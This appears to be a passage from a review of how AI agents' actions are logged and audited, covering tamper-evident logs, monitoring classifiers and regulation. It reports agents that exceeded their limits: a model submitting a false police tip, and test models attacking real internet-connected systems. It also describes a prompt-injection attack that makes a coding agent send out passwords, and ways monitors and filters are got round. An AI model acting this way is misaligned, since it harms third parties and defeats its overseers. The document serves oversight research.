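| Delivery | Never saw the report | Build | Exposure | Closure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report in the context | 0% | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% | 67.7% |
| Report as a file | 60.3% | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% | 58.0% |
| File, with instructions to round | 55.1% | 66.4% | 89.0% | 81.5% | 59.5% |
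| File, with instructions to use the report | 0% | 63.1% | 95.4% | 98.8% | 66.8% |

With the report in a file, the model computed the right value about as often as before, so bad simulations can't explain most of the loss. It read that value less often and, when it did, was less likely to answer with it. Telling the model which file to trust helped, because it then read the value at the precision the options used, but reminding it to round correctly didn't help.

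The researchers also froze GPT-5.2's runs just after the first successful simulation and continued each one both ways. Delivering the report as a file lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 61.8%. Because the simulation was identical, this is strong evidence that the delivery method caused the drop.

Measuring only accuracy would have missed much of this. GPT-5.4 did not open the report in 42% of its runs, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Some of GPT-5.1's correct answers also lacked support. With the report in its context, it computed, saw and chose the right value on only about 49% of the numeric questions (0.526 × 0.986 × 0.944). Its accuracy on all 158 questions was 65.8%, so it must have got at least another tenth of the numeric ones right by guessing or picking the nearest option.

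Few tools allow such a clean audit. A web search can return different pages when repeated, so the harness would have to save the original results. Matching a pH is also much easier than matching an argument in a report. Showing that an agent saw a value and then gave it as its answer doesn't prove that the value caused the answer, which is why the experiments with altered delivery matter.

### How much one log entry covers

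If an agent loads an archive of 10,000 emails with one call, the harness can log every word, but the log gives almost no indication of which emails affected the answer. Conversely, a script might search all 10,000 emails and print only "41 refunds", so the model reads two words that depend on the whole archive.

Delivering information in smaller pieces gives a more detailed record of what an agent read, but it can also change the agent's behavior. The simulator study let agents request line ranges from the report, so the log showed which sections they had read. But the agents could now choose what to read, and two of the GPT models chose badly enough to lose accuracy.

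#### Recursive language models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) applies the idea to the user's input. The harness stores a long prompt as a variable in a Python session and gives the model little more than the prompt's length and instructions for accessing it. The model writes code to search or split the text and receives a shortened version of what the code prints. The code can also send pieces of the text to other model calls (sub-calls) and store their answers. The process ends when the model returns an answer or names a variable that holds one.

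The design is meant to handle inputs that are too long for the context, but it also produces a detailed access record. The harness can log each line of code, each printout and the text of each sub-call. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) caps printouts at 20,000 characters per block of code, so each logged printout can add only that much text to the main model's context. In a related design from *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), each running copy of the model receives only the text of its own subproblem, so a log of that text covers everything the copy read.

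The table gives scores for GPT-5, with the average cost per task in parentheses. CodeQA consists of questions about software projects, and BrowseComp-Plus requires facts from several documents in a set of 1,000. OOLONG requires classifying and counting nearly every line of a long text, and OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing pairs of entries. The smaller GPT-5-mini handled the sub-calls.

| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
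|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input in the context | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 (too long) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Repeated summaries | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| Code without sub-calls | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Code with sub-calls | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

The version without sub-calls is the easiest to audit. The model reads only what the code prints, and anyone with a copy of the input can rerun that code. This version did nearly as well as the full version on the first two tasks, but much worse on OOLONG, where keyword searches can't replace reading each line.

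Sub-calls have the same problem as the archive. According to the prompt, each can take about 500,000 characters, and the prompt encourages the model to use that capacity. If a sub-call reads that much text and returns "yes", the log shows what went in but not which part produced the answer. Without a warning, Qwen3-Coder made thousands of sub-calls for basic tasks, so Zhang and colleagues told it to put around 200,000 characters into each one, which saved money but made the log less detailed.

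The recursive method's median run cost less than the median run with the input in the context, but some runs went on much longer and became expensive without finding an answer. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) tried the method with two other models, using only 20 questions per condition. On a simple search for a hidden phrase, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 100% in 3.6 seconds on its own and 85% in 89.3 seconds with the recursive method. When sub-calls could make their own sub-calls, it scored 70% and took 344.5 seconds.

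On OOLONG, the method raised DeepSeek's score from 0% to 42.1% but lowered Kimi K2's from 86.6% to 60.0%. Wang found that DeepSeek had located the answers but hadn't put them in the required format, so its 0% is a poor baseline. The method seems most useful when the input doesn't fit in the context window or the model handles long inputs badly.

A fine-grained log can show that an answer came from a model's weights. When asked for the "special magic numbers" hidden in a text, DeepSeek wrongly replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. An auditor with a record of every printout and sub-call could search it for those numbers and, on finding none, conclude that they came from the weights. If the whole text had been in the context, the auditor could still have searched it, but a match somewhere in a million words would have proved little about where the answer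 came from.

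## Logs of agents in use

Searching a log for DeepSeek's magic numbers works only if the log is intact. Researchers can usually assume it is, because they keep the logs of their own experiments. When a company deploys an agent, the people who run it often control its log too, and they may have reasons to change the log after an accident. The log may also contain months of entries that nobody has read.

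### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor has to reach, which should cover what the agent did, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who or what was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected. Each part depends on a separate condition.

| Condition | What the auditor asks | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a database call without the query |
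| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits a blocked attempt and the retry |
| Policy checkability | Did it break a rule? | The log lacks a field that the rule depends on |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The log names the agent that acted but not the one that gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity | Has anyone changed the log? | An administrator can edit entries unnoticed |

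Lifecycle coverage, which means logging each stage of an action, is easy to overlook. Suppose a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether it was a routine message or an attempt to get around the check.

Several conditions have two measures, because one alone can mislead. For actions, coverage is the share of important actions that appear in the log, and fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that those entries contain. If an agent takes 20 important actions and the log lists all of them, but each entry has only two of the eight necessary fields, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 25%. Nian and colleagues call a run auditable when every required measure reaches a threshold, but they give no guidance on where to set the thresholds. They also limit the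 framework to rules that software can check, such as "a person must approve this tool", which excludes rules like "don't reveal anything that could identify the customer".

None of the five conditions requires the log to show which documents influenced an action. Responsibility attribution comes closest, but it traces a chain of people and components, such as from a user to an agent to a tool. A log could therefore meet all five conditions and still not show whether a file the agent read affected the email it sent.

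### How a hash chain reveals changes

Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of integrity:

- **Level 0:** nothing reveals a changed entry.
- **Level 1:** the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but nothing ties their contents together.
- **Level 2:** a hash chain links the entries.
- **Level 3:** digital signatures let an outsider check the log without relying on the system that produced it.

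A hash is a short string that software computes from a text of any length. The same text always gives the same hash, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, and its own hash is computed from its content and that earlier hash together. The hashes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

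| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opened prices.csv | None | a41f |
| 2 | Agent opened salaries.csv | a41f | 7c02 |
| 3 | Agent emailed a supplier | 7c02 | e9d6 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "Agent opened products.csv". Its hash becomes, say, 15b8, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, 7c02, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will notice the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 would also be detectable, because entry 3 would then refer to a missing entry.

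The last entry has no such protection, since no later entry contains its hash. Someone who controls the whole log can also change entry 2 and recompute every hash after it. The new chain is consistent but ends in a different hash, and an auditor will notice only by comparing that hash with a copy of e9d6 kept elsewhere. A signature stops an intruder who doesn't have the key, but a company that signs its own log can rewrite it and sign it again.

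### Three measurements and their limits

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of measurements, all made with tools they built themselves. They haven't yet fully audited any deployed system.

**Security findings.** A program that searches source code for security flaws reported 617 findings in six open-source agent projects, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues call this a lower bound on the problem because they reason that a system with basic security flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy logs. Their reasoning is plausible, but the program didn't measure logging, and 617 isn't a count of confirmed flaws. Only 134 findings were in the highest confidence tier. When a later version of the program scanned the assistant OpenClaw, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives,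 mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions broad privileges. The six projects also include a benchmark and a simulation of human behavior, so the results are weak evidence about commercial agents.

The second tool intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the company's rules, and writes a signed, hash-chained entry. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so this is good evidence that the delay is too small to justify skipping the log. The measurement doesn't include the time a person takes to approve a call, and it doesn't establish that every call went through the tool. The entries also identify the component that made a call more reliably than they identify the chain of agents that led to it.

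**Recovery without logs.** The third method slightly shifts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so an auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. With all agent names removed, its attribution score was 22% to 24%, compared with at most 4% for other methods. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so this result is impressive only if the measure is stricter than picking one agent from the group. The other methods' low scores suggest that it is.

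Even perfect attribution would show only who wrote a passage, not which files the agent had opened or whether it had followed a rule. The method also works only if someone builds the signal into the agents before the logs go missing.

### Records that outsiders can check

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that guards against a rewritten chain by publishing hashes where the agent's operator can't change them. The recorder writes an entry for each action, covering the proposed action, policy checks, human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent used, the code versions in use, and any agent that delegated the task. For retrieved sources, it stores a hash of the content so an auditor can later check whether a document is the version the agent received.

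After every 100 entries, the recorder hashes the entries' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, forming a Merkle tree. The recorder combines the final hash with that of the previous batch and writes the result to a public blockchain, which stores no other information about the entries. To prove that an entry belongs to a batch of 100, the operator must supply only seven other hashes from the tree.

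Each entry takes a median of about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network, at the prices the paper assumes. The table shows how often each version of the system detected tampering in a log of 10,000 entries.

| Tampering | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With published hashes |
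|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two conflicting histories | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The researchers tried each change at ten positions, and the hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the last position. The bottom row covers an operator who shows one history to a customer and another to a regulator. Each history is internally consistent, so the customer and regulator can detect the deception only by checking their histories against a hash that both can look up.

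These percentages apply only to entries that reached the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals. If an agent acts by a route the recorder doesn't watch, or an operator drops an event before the recorder seals the batch, the log has no entry for that event and every hash still matches. Entries written after an attacker has taken over the machine may be false from the start. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the component that carries out tool calls on hardware that can prove which program it is running. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they haven't built it.

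#### Comparing several parties' records

A record kept by another party can reveal an entry missing from an agent's log. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes such records for agents that use services run by other organizations. The document is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It has no official standing, and the May version expired on 19 November 2026.

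In one design, the user's software records requests and approvals, the agent records its actions, and each service records the requests it receives. A shared identifier links the records. If the agent's log shows three requests to a payroll service and the service's log shows four, the auditor knows that one of them is wrong, which a hash chain on the agent's log could not reveal.

The comparison works only if the other party keeps an honest record. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't work if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude.

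### Who should write the entry

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that works with a company's documents. According to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files*, a flaw discovered in 2025 let Copilot users access files without leaving an audit entry, and Microsoft fixed the flaw without notifying customers. For the period before the fix, the lack of an entry is therefore weak evidence that nobody used Copilot to read a file.

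The component that serves the data should write the log entry. If an assistant logs its own file accesses, a fault can let it receive a file without recording the access. This can't happen if the file store writes the entry before it releases the file. Access to any copy of the file that the assistant can read, such as a search index, has to be logged the same way. Kuehlewind and Birkholz also ask services to record each request as the service observed it, not as the agent reported it.

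According to Microsoft's current documentation, the record of each Copilot response lists the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed, whether it read or changed them, whether the attempt succeeded, and how sensitive each resource was. The record can also show that Microsoft's software detected planted instructions in a resource. But none of the common properties in the documentation contains the passage that Copilot read. An auditor can find out that Copilot opened a 90-page contract, but not which clause reached the model or whether it affected the response.

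### Whether anyone reads the log in time

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October. The police called the 81-day delay unacceptable. Anthropic then described the case in an October report on unintended actions by its models on real websites.

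Anthropic could date the tip and describe the assignment that led to it, so some record of the run must have existed, but apparently nobody looked at it in time. An entry showing a test model submitting a form to a murder investigation would have alarmed most people. The 81 days include the time taken both to find the tip and to report it, and better monitoring would shorten only the time taken to find it.

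The police also had a record of the tip in their own system, where it had been treated as spam. Under Kuehlewind and Birkholz's design, the submission would have carried an identifier showing that it came from an agent. The police could then have raised the matter themselves.

#### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic had a similar problem with its cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet, and several models gained access to real systems. Anthropic discovered this by reviewing more than 141,000 past test runs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a wider search found four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner.

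A simpler log, listing outgoing internet connections, might have revealed the problem sooner. The tests were supposed to have no internet access, so the list should have been empty. A single entry would have been enough reason to stop the test, without anyone interpreting what the model was doing.

The transcripts still helped explain why the models acted as they did. For its September assessment, Anthropic edited one transcript to strengthen the signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 recognized that real harm was more likely but still attacked them. This intervention test on a record from an actual incident suggests that the false statement that everything was simulated doesn't fully explain the behavior. The test required the full text the model had received, so a list of tool calls would not have been enough. Anthropic also found no attempt by the models to conceal evidence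 of their actions.

Anthropic has since begun checking some actions before they run. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might not have stopped the false tip, because that model's assignment included visiting web pages. In the October report, Anthropic said it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

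### Reviewing only part of the log

Reviewers often have to connect several log entries to find out what went wrong. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that reads a bug report containing planted instructions, then sends out the developer's passwords and deletes the project's history. The log shows only a series of ordinary tool calls. A reviewer has to connect the bug report with the agent's later actions, which is possible only if the log contains the report's text.

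Language models can review logs in this way, but having one check every action is expensive. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tested a cheaper method:

1. Before each action, simple rules check the action and the earlier log for risky patterns, such as an outgoing transfer after the agent has read sensitive data.
2. If a rule matches, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reads the recent log and judges the action benign, suspicious or malicious.
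3. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the run, and the system blocks the action and stops the agent.

The researchers had a language model use practice runs to improve the rules and the reviewer's instructions. They then tested the method on 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, 81 of them unsafe.

| Method | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Reviews per run | Tokens per run |
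|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Selective, before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Selective, after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned method used 69% fewer tokens and raised half as many false alarms, but it missed more than a quarter of the unsafe runs. Its detection rate also depends partly on refusals by Anthropic's safety filter, which sometimes blocked the model from reviewing a log. The researchers counted each refusal as a detection. In one case, a task that called for taking screenshots "silently" triggered the filter, and removing that word ended the refusal. Of the tuned method's 59 detections, 14 rested only on refusals. Without them, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%, compared with at least 64.2% for reviewing every action.

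The test was also easier than real use because Zhang and colleagues kept only runs that two separate labels clearly marked as safe or unsafe. On another set of runs, the tuned method flagged 24.2% of the safe ones, so the 5.9% rate may not carry over to other work. Even at 5.9%, reviewing 481 million harmless transcripts would produce about 28 million false alarms. Everyday transcripts probably trigger fewer alarms than runs from a safety benchmark, but the rate would have to be far lower for people to check every alarm.

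#### What the reviewer doesn't see

Reviewing every action caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned method missed. In five of those runs, the rules had skipped the decisive action. Two of these actions were browser clicks that the log identified by element number instead of the button's text. As in Proposition 1, the missing field made it impossible to write a rule that identified what the agent had clicked.

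The reviewer gets the agent's messages and commands in full, but the system shortens ordinary tool output, such as web pages, to save tokens. This may remove a planted instruction far down a page. The reviewer can then judge what the agent did better than what led it to do so. The full log can still contain the page, so an investigator could look it up later.

Better-organized entries also make searching easier. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulated incidents, a text search for policy checks returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant. A search using the recorder's separate policy-check field returned only that one. The researchers planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, so searches in real incidents will probably be less precise.

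### The cost of keeping everything

A complete log has to contain everything the agent received, including private messages and confidential files. In the train example, it would hold a second copy of another customer's booking, which everyone with access to the log could read. This conflicts with laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organizations to keep no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but don't offer a way to resolve it.

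Bindschaedler and colleagues reduce the problem by encrypting the contents of each entry with its own key. The chain holds only hashes and basic details, such as the tool's name and the time. An auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand gets three keys and can check that those entries are authentic without reading the rest. But if a court orders the operator to hand over the key for a whole batch, the auditor can read every entry in it. An auditor who sees only selected entries might also miss the file that mattered, since the tool's name and the time don't show what a file contained.

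Linking several parties' records creates its own privacy risk, because an identifier that lets an auditor follow a task across five services may also let those services track the user. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service or encrypting the identifier so that only auditors can read it.

Companies also have a financial reason to keep fewer records. Microsoft includes audit logs for its own AI products in the standard service, but charges by the number of records for other companies' AI applications and keeps those records for 180 days. If someone discovered a problem with such an application after seven months of use, the first month's records would be gone unless the customer had saved a copy.

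### What the rules require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs are meant to help identify risks, support monitoring after a system is on the market, and let the organizations that use it oversee its operation. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the article doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering. A log at level 0 of Nian and colleagues' scale might therefore satisfy the article.

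The duty doesn't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Many ordinary agents will probably never be subject to them, because the Act reserves the high-risk category for sensitive uses such as hiring.

A meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 produced a broader but nonbinding standard. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries agreed on research priorities, and a companion report made auditability one of ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, authorized people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterward. According to the report, developers should log inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, and the companies that deploy agents should protect the logs from tampering and use them to trigger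 alerts. Whoever runs a system that coordinates several agents is responsible for keeping their records consistent.

Under the principle, developers should also record how retrieved information influenced the agent's decisions, which comes close to requiring a faithful record. But a harness can't observe that influence, and the model's own account of it may be wrong. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their recorder, partly because it may contain private information and because some model providers forbid customers to log it. A developer could follow the principle more reliably by saving the exact context and model version, so that an investigator can later rerun the step with a document removed or changed.
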